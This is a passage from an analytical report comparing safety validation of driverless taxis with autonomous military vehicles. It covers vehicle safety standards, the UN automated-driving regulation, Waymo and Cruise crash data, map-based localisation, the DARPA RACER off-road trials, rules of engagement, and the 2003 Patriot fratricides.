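Like the army with its supply vehicle, companies that run driverless taxis rely on learned detectors that nobody can fully specify or test in every condition. But the taxis have driven hundreds of millions of miles on public roads, and the US government publishes their crash reports, so outsiders can check how well the civilian approach has worked.

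### Four voluntary standards

ISO 26262, the oldest of the main civilian standards, was first published in 2011, with a second edition in 2018. It deals with harm caused by malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, such as a memory fault that freezes the picture from the delivery van's camera. Engineers rate each hazardous event for severity (0 to 3), exposure (0 to 4) and controllability (0 to 3). Exposure is how often the vehicle is in a situation where the event could do harm, and a higher controllability rating means the harm would be harder for the people involved to avoid. If no rating is zero, engineers can add the three to find the level of rigour. A total of 10 gives level D, the strictest, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Below that, ordinary quality management is enough.

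Brake failure on a city street could kill someone (3), the van is on such streets every day (4), and nobody on board can intervene (3), so the braking system needs level D. With a driver who could usually stop the van some other way, controllability might be 2 and the level C. Removing the driver therefore raises the level of rigour, much as it does under MIL-STD-882E. ISO 26262 suggests a numerical target for random hardware faults, which at level D is less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. For software, it prescribes working methods instead of a failure rate.

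A neural network that misses a pedestrian is usually working as its developers built it. If low sun washes out the camera image and the detector reports an empty road, nothing has broken, so ISO 26262 is of little help. ISO 21448, published in its full form in 2022, covers this kind of harm. Engineers look for conditions such as low sun, known in the standard as triggering conditions, and then redesign the system or narrow its operational design domain to deal with them. They must also search for unknown hazardous situations until they can argue that the remaining ones are acceptably rare. The developer decides how rare is acceptable and how much testing is needed to show it. The standard covers foreseeable misuse but not deliberate attacks, which would be a serious omission for the supply vehicle.

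UL 4600, a US standard from 2020, requires a safety case for the whole vehicle, including its maintenance and any remote support. It lists many topics that the case must address, including some that matter only because there is no driver, such as who notices when a passenger's coat is caught in the door. An independent assessor checks the case. The standard sets no pass mark or minimum mileage, but developers must choose measurements that would show, once the vehicle is in service, if a claim in the case is no longer true.

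Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, similarly recommended that a safety case address whether a vehicle is trustworthy enough to deploy and whether it will stay so as its surroundings and the threats to it change. In their view, proofs about small changes to a single image do not support a claim that the whole system is robust.

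The newest of the four, ISO/PAS 8800, was published in December 2024 and extends the two older ISO standards to AI in road vehicles. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a provisional document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to derive safety requirements for the AI component, analyse how faults in the data could make it unsafe, and argue from the evidence that the component meets its requirements. For the van, the data analysis would lead developers to count the wheelchair users in the training pictures.

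All four standards are voluntary. A customer can write one into a contract, and a regulator may accept compliance as evidence, but compliance alone does not make a vehicle legal to sell. Developers also have to work out how the standards fit together. Bloomfield and colleagues found that standards for autonomous vehicles often duplicate one another and may not be aligned.

### Who approves the vehicle

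In the European Union, an authority must test and approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it, a process called type approval. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting the federal safety standards, as the law firm Sidley explains in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes those standards, can investigate afterwards and press for a recall. The law requires the standards to be specific and objective, which suits brakes and seat belts, but it is hard to write such a test for recognising people. According to Sidley, as of March 2026 the EU had an extensive regulation on automated driving, while the United States had no federal one and left much of the matter to individual states.

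Both systems developed around tests that represent real use well enough. In *Automotive and defence can learn from each other*, Helen Monkhouse, a safety engineer at the vehicle engineering company HORIBA MIRA, points out that real collisions rarely happen at the exact speed and angle of a laboratory crash test, but manufacturers can still extrapolate from the test to real collisions. She thinks an automated vehicle is far more likely to meet a situation nobody has validated it for. In the car industry, she says, a vehicle that performs as required in the tests gets its approval, while aerospace authorities examine much more closely how engineers got those results and how they will maintain them.

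A new UN regulation on automated driving brings car regulation closer to the aerospace approach. Manufacturers will have to run an audited safety management system throughout the vehicle's life, show that their simulators are credible, record safety data on board, and monitor and report what happens on the road. They must support all this with a safety case. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human. The draft that Sidley reviewed contains requirements such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision", but no numerical thresholds. An authority in Europe will therefore have to judge whether a manufacturer's ten million test pictures are enough, as the official who signs off on the supply vehicle must.

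The regulation, provisionally numbered 185, is still a draft and not in force as of early December 2026. Governments adopted it in Geneva on 24 June in two votes, described in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. One vote was under a 1958 agreement with 62 parties, which lets a vehicle approved in one country go on sale in the others without further checks. The other added the same rules to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, China and Canada but does not provide for this mutual recognition. UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but the United Nations' (2026) formal notice of 30 July gives parties to the 1958 agreement six months to object. The regulation will therefore take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of those parties, meaning at least 13 of the 62, object.

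The EU incorporates regulations adopted under the 1958 agreement into its type approval system (European Commission, 2025). The text has no automatic effect in the United States, and Sidley considers it almost certain that the government will not make it law.

### From 275 million miles to the latest record

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, estimated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the zero-failure formula, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. The estimate became a standard argument that test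 driving could not prove these vehicles safe.

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project and now runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has since driven about that far. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 on its *Safety Impact* page. The total was 170.7 million at the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). At that pace, Waymo would have passed 275 million in early July.

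Passing that mileage is not enough to meet RAND's test, which also requires that nobody died. Waymo's page combines deaths and serious injuries, and its percentages imply about three such crashes, compared with 58 for human drivers. If one of the three was fatal, the formula would require about 435 million miles. The choice of human benchmark matters just as much. In the cities and years covered by a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles. This figure counts vehicles in fatal crashes, not deaths. At that rate, about six of a fleet's vehicles would be involved in fatal crashes over 271 million miles, and a record of one or none would be hard to attribute to chance.

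Less severe crashes are more frequent, so researchers can compare them with more confidence:

| Comparison | Driverless miles | Injuries | Wider measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo researchers, 2024 | 7.1 million | 80% fewer injury crashes | 55% fewer police-reported crashes |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | 92% fewer injury claims | 88% fewer property-damage claims |
| IIHS, 2026 | About 50 million | 81% fewer injury crashes | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes |
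| Waymo, through June 2026 | 271.3 million | 82% fewer injury crashes | 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag inflated |

The paper in the first row and a 2025 successor both appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and Waymo employees led both. The successor covered 56.7 million miles and found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The insurance study also compared Waymo with drivers of the newest cars, which have more safety equipment, and the reductions were only slightly smaller, at 90 and 86 per cent.

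The most useful check is the IIHS study *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), because Waymo did not write it. The study started with 977 crashes that companies had reported to NHTSA between 2021 and 2024. Companies had to report almost any contact, while human drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported, so a direct comparison would be biased against self-driving vehicles. To correct for this, the researchers read every crash narrative and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Of the 736 relevant crashes, 22 per cent met that standard. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. This is a reduction of 68 per cent, with an uncertainty range of 60 to 75 per cent.

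Waymo and IIHS both estimate a reduction in injury crashes of about 80 per cent, although their human benchmarks are very different. Waymo's benchmark is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, which includes an allowance for unreported crashes and extra weight for the dense districts where its taxis work. The IIHS benchmark is 1.49. Comparing Waymo's own rate of 0.67 with the IIHS benchmark would give a reduction of only 55 per cent, but it would mix two definitions of an injury crash. Because the two estimates agree when each uses a single definition, the reduction is probably real and large.

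The result covers only one company in a few warm cities. The comparisons leave out freeways, and Waymo acknowledges that its cities have no appreciable snow. In the IIHS data, Waymo had 76 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in Phoenix and 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco, but about 3 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, which lowers the number of injuries even if the driving is no safer. No other company publishes enough mileage data to calculate its crash rate, and IIHS president David Harkey said in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

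These studies also do not show that Waymo meets the UN's criterion of a competent human driver, because the human crash rates include people who were drunk, drowsy or looking at their phones. If, to use invented numbers, such drivers covered a tenth of the miles but had half the crashes, everyone else would crash at 56 per cent of the average rate. A 68 per cent reduction against the average would then be a 42 per cent reduction against competent drivers. Waymo would like to make this comparison, but nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

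These miles also came too late to help with the original decision. Waymo drove only 74,000 driverless miles in 2020, the year it opened its service to the public in Phoenix. It decides whether to release each version of its software using a safety case, and treats the crash statistics as a later check on that process. The statistics are good evidence that Waymo's process works, but much weaker evidence that US regulation does, because another company, Cruise, put driverless cars on the streets of San Francisco under the same federal rules.

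### The Cruise crash and the school buses

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car detected her and braked hard but hit her, and she ended up underneath it. It then pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise stopped driverless operations that month. Mary Cummings, an engineering professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, describes the crash in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026) and says the pedestrian spent almost a year in hospital.

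Cummings also notes that the car had predicted a collision at least seven seconds before the impact, but it sped up and did not sound its horn. She attributes the dragging to computer vision's lack of memory, so that the software "forgot" the woman once she was out of sight. Cruise gave a narrower cause in its recall notice, saying that the software had mistaken the crash for a side impact, after which the car was supposed to clear the road.

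On Cruise's account, the fallback of pulling over after a collision caused the worst of the avoidable harm. Pulling over is sensible if a passing van has clipped the car, but dangerous if someone is underneath. This harm could occur without any part of the car failing, so it is the kind that ISO 21448 covers. The car had no sensor that could see under it, but its accelerometers had registered the impact, and it already had enough information to follow a rule to stay put after hitting a person.

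Waymo's cars repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped to let children on or off, which US law forbids because a child may step out from in front of the bus. In December 2025 the company recalled the software in its whole fleet. Cummings reports no injuries.

Crash comparisons would not have revealed this failure, because there was no crash. The cars were breaking a basic written traffic rule while the company's injury rate was far below that of human drivers. A fleet can have a low average crash rate and still behave dangerously in a rare situation, and here the children at the bus stop bear all of that risk. Testers therefore have to verify compliance with each important traffic rule separately, however good the overall statistics are.

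### What Cummings found in the 2023 crashes

Cummings uses the crashes of self-driving cars in California in 2023 to argue about how armed forces should test weapons. She sorts the crashes into four classes:

- Possible false detections (50 per cent), in which a car brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there and the vehicle behind runs into it.
- Unexpected actions by others (33 per cent), which include the Cruise crash.
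- Missed detections (10 per cent), such as driving into poles, gates and flooded roads.
- Planning mistakes (7 per cent), in which the car sees the scene correctly but chooses a bad manoeuvre, often around bicycles.

In her account, developers had anticipated only the two smallest classes, and the other two appeared after the cars were in use on real roads.

The sample behind these percentages is small and old. Her analysis doesn't give the number of crashes, but Teoh and colleagues found only 224 relevant reports for the whole country in 2023. If 150 of them came from California, the 7 per cent would be about ten crashes. Cruise, which has since closed its taxi service, had more than twice as many police-reportable driverless crashes that year as Waymo. Waymo had driven only about 10 million driverless miles by the end of 2023, so more than 95 per cent of its driverless miles were driven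 later, with presumably better software.

The largest class of crashes also depends on an inference, because a crash report can establish that another vehicle hit the car from behind, but seldom that the car had braked for an obstacle that was not there. Cummings finds it worrying that self-driving cars were hit from behind in half of their crashes, against about 30 per cent for human drivers. But a car that avoids other kinds of crash will have a larger share of this kind even if it brakes perfectly. If human drivers have ten crashes over some distance and are hit from behind in three of them, the share is 30 per cent. A self-driving car that has four crashes over the same distance and is hit from behind in two has a share of 50 per cent, but it is hit from behind less often.

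Waymo's later record fits this explanation. Front-to-rear collisions make up about 48 per cent of its injury crashes through June 2026, compared with 17 per cent in the human benchmark. Waymo still had fewer of these collisions, 88 where human drivers would have had 169. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars were hit from behind at a rate 40 per cent lower than human drivers' cars, but this estimate is based on only 13 such crashes, so the true rate could be anywhere from 65 per cent lower to 3 per cent higher.

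This does not rule out phantom braking. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, covers every company that reports to NHTSA and finds that in the more serious rear-end crashes, automated cars were struck about eight times as often as they struck another vehicle, while for human drivers the two were equally common. Jang sees no sign that abrupt braking explains any of this, because automated cars in rear-end crashes were stationary less often than human-driven ones (52 per cent against 65 per cent). That is weak reassurance, since a car that brakes suddenly for an obstacle that isn't there may well still be moving when the vehicle behind hits it. Settling the question would require the cars' own sensor recordings.

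Cummings's claim that the two largest classes emerged only after deployment also needs qualifying. Favarò, Nader and colleagues (2017), in *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California*, studied all 26 accidents that companies reported from road tests in the state between September 2014 and March 2017, when a trained driver had to sit behind the wheel. In most of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. *Autonomous Vehicles*, a study of the first twelve accidents, often traced the cause to other drivers who had expected the car to behave differently. In the only accident it attributed to the automated car, the car had wrongly expected another vehicle to give way. Road testing with safety drivers had therefore revealed early examples of both classes years before Waymo carried its first public passengers without a driver. The companies still lacked a solution,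 and perhaps did not know how common these crashes would be.

### Do weapons need physical trials?

Cummings concludes that nobody should rely on simulation alone to test AI in weapons, because simulation may never reveal some failures, and that governments should invest in physical test ranges. The early accident reports support the first conclusion. The accidents happened during physical testing, and a simulator would have reproduced them only if its programmers had already known how human drivers react to a hesitant self-driving car.

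The argument for test ranges is less direct. The companies learned about these failures on public roads, among people who had not agreed to take part and did not know what the car would do. A range where trained staff drive the other vehicles to a script could miss the same failures as a simulator. Testing there would also be slow, because ten vehicles each driving 100 miles a day would take almost three years to cover a million miles, and a fleet as good as Waymo's would have about one police-reportable crash in that distance. Testers therefore have to provoke rare failures rather than wait for them, using an opposing team of the kind that Directive 3000.09 already calls for, and then correct their simulators with the results.

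She also objects that no company runs a truly self-driving car, because remote staff help the vehicles when they get confused, and that any claim that AI drives better than people is therefore false. The crash comparisons still hold for the service as a whole, including its remote staff. But her objection matters more for weapons than for taxis, because an armed vehicle whose radio link is jammed would lose that help, and the taxis' record does not show how well they would drive without it.

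Her case against generative AI in weapons is dated because it relies largely on studies of GPT-4 and other models from 2024 or earlier, which much stronger models have since replaced. She uses these studies to claim, for example, that such systems manage at best 53 per cent on spatial reasoning tasks and cannot reliably solve mathematical problems. The claim about mathematics is plainly out of date. Her concern that such a model may respond differently to the same input does not depend on those scores, and a weapon that used a current model would still need trials of that model.

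Armed forces may also learn more slowly from their trials than the taxi companies have from their crashes. No public database exists for the failures of military systems. Cummings credits the sharing of accident reports with solving many of commercial aviation's problems with automation in the 1990s, and complains that self-driving companies share too little. But those companies must report their crashes to NHTSA, and Teoh and colleagues, Jang and Cummings herself used these reports in their studies. The reports are biased, however, because the companies write the narratives. When Jang had a language model read them, it identified the automated car as the striking vehicle in only 7 of the 26 crashes where the recorded points of contact showed that it was.

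## Why a mapped road is easier to validate for than a battlefield

The best evidence for the safety of driverless taxis comes from streets that Waymo mapped in advance, where most people follow published traffic rules. The argument that armies cannot expect equally good evidence rests on five differences: a battlefield has no dependable map, its rules are hard to turn into tests, the enemy tries to deceive the machine, stopping may be dangerous, and wars are too rare and too varied to supply much data. Each difference applies to only some military tasks.

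### Aircraft, cars and targets

Some military tasks are easier than driving. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare*, Cummings (2017) compared tasks by how much a machine has to know about its surroundings. A drone flying between two points needs a map of routes, tall obstacles and no-fly zones, along with satellite coordinates for its destination and a radar to confirm that its altitude is clear. Its sensors are mature, and there are few obstacles in the air. A driverless car needs a similar map, but it must also track every nearby vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist and estimate where each will be in a few seconds, using less reliable sensors.

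Identifying a target can be far harder than driving. Cummings thought a drone could plausibly hit a fixed target on a military base, since many countries already had missiles that did so. But she judged it "multiple orders of magnitude more difficult" to identify a specific truck carrying specific people, with enough certainty to fire, than to tell a car from a bicycle at close range. When she repeated the argument in Chatham House's *Disruption Anticipated* (2018), she added that even the easier task could go wrong. In March 2018, a self-driving car in Tempe, Arizona, had killed a pedestrian it failed to detect, reportedly in near-ideal conditions.

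Her computer vision figures are long out of date. One algorithm she cites named objects correctly 15.8 per cent of the time. Her ranking holds up better, because it depends mainly on how much a machine must find out for itself. By that measure, a cargo drone flying between two friendly bases should be easier to validate than a delivery van in a city. However, her account of drones assumes satellite navigation works, and in Ukraine both armies jam it.

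### Matching laser scans to a stored map

Before Waymo offers rides in a city, its staff drive the streets and record them with laser scanners. Engineers turn the recordings into a detailed three-dimensional map of kerbs, walls and poles, called a prior map, and mark the lanes, stop lines and traffic lights on it.

In service, the car starts with a rough guess of its position, perhaps from satellite navigation. Its scanner measures the distance to surfaces all around it, and the software places these points on the map as if the guess were right. If the guess is forty centimetres too far to the left, the kerbs and walls in the scan will be forty centimetres out of line with those on the map. A common way to measure the mismatch is

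E(x, y, θ) = d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²

where x and y are the car's position, θ is its heading, and each d is the distance from one laser point to the nearest surface on the map. The software adjusts x, y and θ until E stops falling. By repeating this several times a second, it can usually keep the position accurate to about ten centimetres.

A map gives testers a finite list of junctions to cover. If a service area has 3,000 junctions, a team can simulate each of them in twenty combinations of light and traffic, for a total of 60,000 tests. Without a map, the software must work out from each view which way the lanes run and which traffic light applies to the car, so testers must sample from every junction that might exist. The map also helps the car pick out whatever is new or movable, since a person or a parked van appears in the scan but not on the map. It doesn't help the car recognise the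 person, so the detector needs as much testing as it would without a map.

The car can also detect when the map is no longer valid, which gives engineers an unusually direct warning of distribution shift. If E stays high no matter how the software adjusts the position, something has changed, and the car can slow down or request help.

War removes these benefits. Shelling turns kerbs and walls into rubble, so the scan no longer matches the map. Smoke and dust scatter the laser light and produce points where there is no surface. On open ground the scan may fit the map almost equally well in many places, because flat sand looks the same five metres further on. A vehicle there depends more on satellite navigation, which the enemy can jam. It can still estimate its position from its wheels and motion sensors, but if they are wrong by 1 per cent of the distance travelled, it will be 100 metres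 off after ten kilometres. An army also can't send a survey car through enemy territory to make the map, although drones and satellites can do part of the job.

*High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* (2026) shows how much an autonomous vehicle can do with a good map and a good signal. It describes a full-size military buggy that drove itself over rough ground with a single sensor, a combined satellite and inertial unit whose typical position error was 3.6 centimetres. The buggy used no camera or laser scanner because a 3D reconstruction of the site had already given it the terrain and every obstacle. This design was reasonable for a study of vehicle control at the limits of mobility. In combat, though, the buggy would lose its accurate position if its satellite signal were jammed, and it would drive into any crater newer than the reconstruction.

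### Driving without a map

Cars can drive on roads without detailed maps. Tesla and the British company Wayve have developed software that drives from live sensor data without a stored 3D map, and Tesla began carrying paying passengers in Austin, Texas, in 2025, at first with an employee in the car. This does not weaken the claim that a map makes a car's driving easier to validate. The only crash record large enough for outsiders to check, Waymo's, comes from cars that use maps.

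Off-road programmes provide more direct evidence about driving without maps. DARPA's Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency (RACER) programme began in 2021 and was close to its end in January 2026. It aimed to develop software that could drive any suitably equipped vehicle across country at useful speeds. Inside GNSS's *DARPA’s RACER Autonomy Stack Shows Ground Vehicles Can Navigate Without GPS* notes that the programme assumed from the start that satellite navigation would be unreliable or unavailable.

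In one of the programme's experiments, according to Army Technology, teams completed more than 55 driverless runs of about four to eleven miles, at up to 25 miles an hour. A later experiment, in Texas in late 2023, was a better test of unfamiliar ground. DARPA's *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024) reports that two teams had never worked at the site or seen sensor data from it, and had no practice before the official courses began. Their uncrewed vehicles completed over 30 runs of three to ten miles through trees, ditches and creek crossings, at up to 30 miles an hour, and did equally well at night.

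The runs covered a little over 150 miles. Even if there were no failures, the zero-failure formula would support only a claim of fewer than one failure every 50 miles. DARPA does not report how many runs the teams attempted or how often people had to intervene, though it set a goal of fewer interventions for the next phase. The results are good evidence that a vehicle can cross unmapped country, but the sample is far too small to show that it can do so as safely as a taxi drives in Phoenix.

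Without a map, an off-road vehicle has to judge the ground from its sensors as it drives. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, a member of one of the two teams, built an off-road system called X-Racer. According to *RoadRunner M&M* (2024), X-Racer can be unreliable at long range and high speed, where laser returns are sparse, and it needs half a second to turn sensor data into an estimate of where the vehicle can drive. At 30 miles an hour the vehicle covers almost seven metres in that time. If it then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, a plausible figure for dirt, it needs another 22 metres to stop, so it has to judge the ground almost 30 metres ahead. A learned alternative, described in *RoadRunner* (2024), did better than X-Racer beyond 25 metres, but neither system could get information about ground hidden behind the top of a hill.

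RACER's designers handle hidden ground by having the vehicle predict what is there. DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) compares this to a driver who does not brake at the top of a hill on a country road, because roads seldom end without warning. A car with a prior map wouldn't have to guess what is over the hill, but an off-road vehicle does, and an enemy who knows how it guesses can dig a trench just behind the crest.

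DARPA reports that engineers can now retrain the software for new terrain in a day, compared with weeks for earlier systems, though each new version still needs its own trials.

### One traffic rule and one engagement rule

Traffic law is public, changes slowly and applies to everyone on the road. Monkhouse argues that busy streets are manageable for automated vehicles because the rules are clear. Much of traffic law can also be turned into tests that a computer can score.

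In many countries a driver must stop at an amber light unless the car is too close to stop safely. To test this, engineers must first define "safely". Suppose they choose a reaction time of half a second and gentle braking at 3 metres per second squared. A car at 50 kilometres an hour then needs about 39 metres to stop. The requirement becomes that a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour and more than 39 metres from the stop line when the light turns amber must stop before the line. The car's log records its speed and position, the map shows the stop line, and the signal's records show when the light changed. A program can check a million approaches overnight. Some rules are hard to test this way, such as the duty to drive with due care, and a police officer can overrule the light. But engineers can test most of the rules that matter at a junction.

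Rules of engagement are different. Suppose the armed supply vehicle's orders allow it to fire on a person who shows hostile intent, which US forces define as the threat of imminent use of force. A team could try to make this testable with the rule "The gun may fire if a person carries a weapon, comes within 100 metres, and keeps approaching for five seconds after a spoken warning."

| Part of the test | Amber light | Hostile intent |
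|---|---|---|
| What the machine measures | Speed, distance to the line, colour of the light | Objects in a person's hands, movement, response to a warning |
| What decides the right answer | The same quantities | What the person means to do |
| How testers learn the right answer | From the signal's records and the map | In a trial, from the script; in use, often never |
| Who can read the rule | Anyone | Often only people with a security clearance |
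| How often it changes | Rarely | Potentially with every mission |

Testers can verify the new rule with actors, dummy rifles and a stopwatch, but the rule fails validation because its three conditions are not the same as hostile intent. A shepherd who carries a rifle against wolves and doesn't understand the warning meets all three, while an attacker about to set off a roadside bomb by phone meets none. Adjusting the distance or the waiting time will only change which people the rule gets wrong. A trial can't show whether the rule recognizes hostile intent, because the actors are hostile only by script and behave as the testers imagine hostile people would.

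The law of war requires two further judgements. Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objects, but a fighter who has surrendered is protected and may look much like one who has paused to reload. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A truck next to two civilians might be carrying bread, or rockets that a crew will fire at a town within minutes. The advantage of destroying it depends on the commander's plan and on intelligence that the autonomous vehicle's cameras cannot supply, and there is no agreed way to weigh that advantage against civilian harm.

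People also misjudge intent. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) draws on combat in Afghanistan in 2009 to argue for human judgement, even though people made the mistake in its title. Testers have no reliable record of how often soldiers misjudge intent, which makes it harder still to set a pass mark.

*AI and Autonomy in War*, by the US research organisation CNA, offers a partial solution. It points out that no weapon decides to use force in isolation, because commanders, planners and intelligence staff make many decisions before anyone activates it. If they settle who the enemy is and where civilians are, the software can be given a narrower task, such as checking whether a vehicle is the one in a photograph. CNA also wants to keep AI out of "signature strikes", in which forces attack people whose identity they don't know because their behaviour resembles that of fighters. The rule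 about the rifle, the distance and the warning has the same weakness, since it also infers who is a fighter from how people behave.

### Narrow rules and the Patriot shootings of 2003

Some engagement rules are simpler than traffic law. A warship might allow its guns to fire at any object that flies below 30 metres, travels faster than 250 metres a second and is heading for the ship. Radar can measure all three conditions, and few objects other than anti-ship missiles meet them. Testing this rule is easier than testing whether a driverless taxi can cope with a school run. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists several systems with automatic modes that armed forces have fielded for decades, including the Phalanx gun, the US Navy's Aegis system and the US Army's Patriot.

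CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* describes how Aegis crews can switch on separate rules, called doctrines, for identifying and engaging aircraft and missiles. In the most automatic setting, the system fires at threats that meet set parameters unless a person stops it. The Navy nevertheless trains its crews to prefer human decisions. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly identified the plane as civilian and climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, reported a descending military aircraft.

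The Patriot shootings show what happens when a narrow rule is applied in surroundings it does not suit. Patriot, an air and missile defence system, used hand-written rules in 2003, so learning did not cause its failures. During the invasion of Iraq that year, its task was to shoot down ballistic missiles, and it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's radar displayed it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The battery sent a coded radio challenge, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), and got no reply. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, and their missile killed both airmen.

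The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists many contributing causes. The aircraft's IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the cockpit did not display. The battery lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft were using. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had little idea what else was in the air. The criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because engineers had based them on missiles from around the world rather than on those Iraq had. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent, and the system would probably have reclassified it if the battery's crew had waited.

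DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement. The object also met every stated criterion, so a verification test would have passed this engagement. But the criteria could not distinguish an enemy missile from a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

Commanders responded by keeping launchers on standby, so that someone could check again before the system fired. But on 2 April another Patriot missile shot down a US Navy F/A-18C near Karbala and killed its pilot, according to CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet*. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, writes that radar interference had produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the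 launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor switched on its own seeker to search for the nonexistent missile and found the jet instead.

The Defense Science Board (2005) thought that Patriot's largely automatic operation would suit a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for Iraq. In thirty days the system engaged nine enemy missiles, at least eight of them successfully, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. It also mistakenly fired on two of those aircraft. That was only about one mistake per 20,000 sorties, but it was 18 per cent of Patriot's eleven engagements. If the enemy had fired 900 missiles while friendly aircraft flew only 410 sorties, the same error rate per sortie would have produced an expected 0.02 mistaken shootings. Testers can therefore learn little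 from a system's error rate in a trial about what share of its shots will be mistakes unless they also know how many friendly and enemy aircraft and missiles will be in the sky.

Hawley traces the mismatch to Patriot's origins. Engineers had adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there would be few friendly aircraft to hit. Patriot worked in lower and much more crowded air, so the army was using it outside the conditions its automatic mode was meant for.

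A lack of tests was only part of the problem, since better trials would not have saved the three airmen unless somebody had acted on the results. The Defense Science Board noted that IFF had already performed badly in many training exercises and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Hawley warned about the automatic mode in an unpublished paper in 1992, and similar incidents occurred in operational tests before the war. He writes that they still occurred in tests of later software, particularly when events did not follow the script.

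### Road users and enemies

Most people on a road want to avoid a crash, and they make up for some of a driverless car's mistakes. If the car hesitates at a junction, other drivers usually wait or go round it. Developers can use recordings of thousands of pedestrians to predict how others will behave, because pedestrians have little reason to become unpredictable. There are exceptions, such as the protesters in San Francisco who disabled driverless taxis in 2023 by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. But they wanted the cars to stop, which a driverless car does anyway when it cannot interpret its surroundings.

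On a battlefield, an enemy deliberately creates the situations in which a machine does worst. Jamming is the crudest method, and a vehicle can at least detect that it has lost its signal. Spoofing, or sending false satellite signals, is more dangerous because the vehicle may assign full confidence to a wrong position. Matching laser scans to a map can reveal the error, but only where the map is still accurate.

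Decoys can make a detector's requirements inadequate. Ukraine has built wooden copies of its rocket launchers to draw Russian missiles. A detector that labels such a copy "rocket launcher" is doing what it was trained to do, and a more accurate detector of the same kind would be fooled just as easily. Engineers can add a heat sensor and require a warm engine. But the enemy can then put a stove in the decoy, so the engineers need a new requirement and new trials against an opposing team.

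Making a system more suspicious of decoys or more careful with friendly aircraft can increase the opposite error. In January 2024 a drone killed US troops at the Tower 22 base in Jordan. *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024) reports preliminary findings that the defenders may have taken it for a returning American drone. Stricter criteria might have saved the Tornado in 2003, but the defenders at Tower 22 seem to have been too slow to suspect an attack.

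Monkhouse observes, however, that the ground a military vehicle crosses is typically simpler than a city full of vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, even if somebody may attack it there. The people who work around it also usually have extensive training, while a taxi must deal with untrained passengers and passers-by. On a guarded supply route far behind the front, these advantages may outweigh the threat of deception, and the army's vehicle could be easier to validate than the van. Her point applies much less to fighting in a town, where the vehicle faces both crowded streets and an enemy.

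### When stopping is not safe

A self-driving taxi that can't work out what is happening can usually brake to a halt. This makes validation easier, because testers only have to show that the car handles common situations well, detects uncommon ones, and stops without causing a crash. Stopping is sometimes wrong, for instance on a railway crossing or in front of a fire engine, but developers can list most of these cases and mark the fixed locations on the map.

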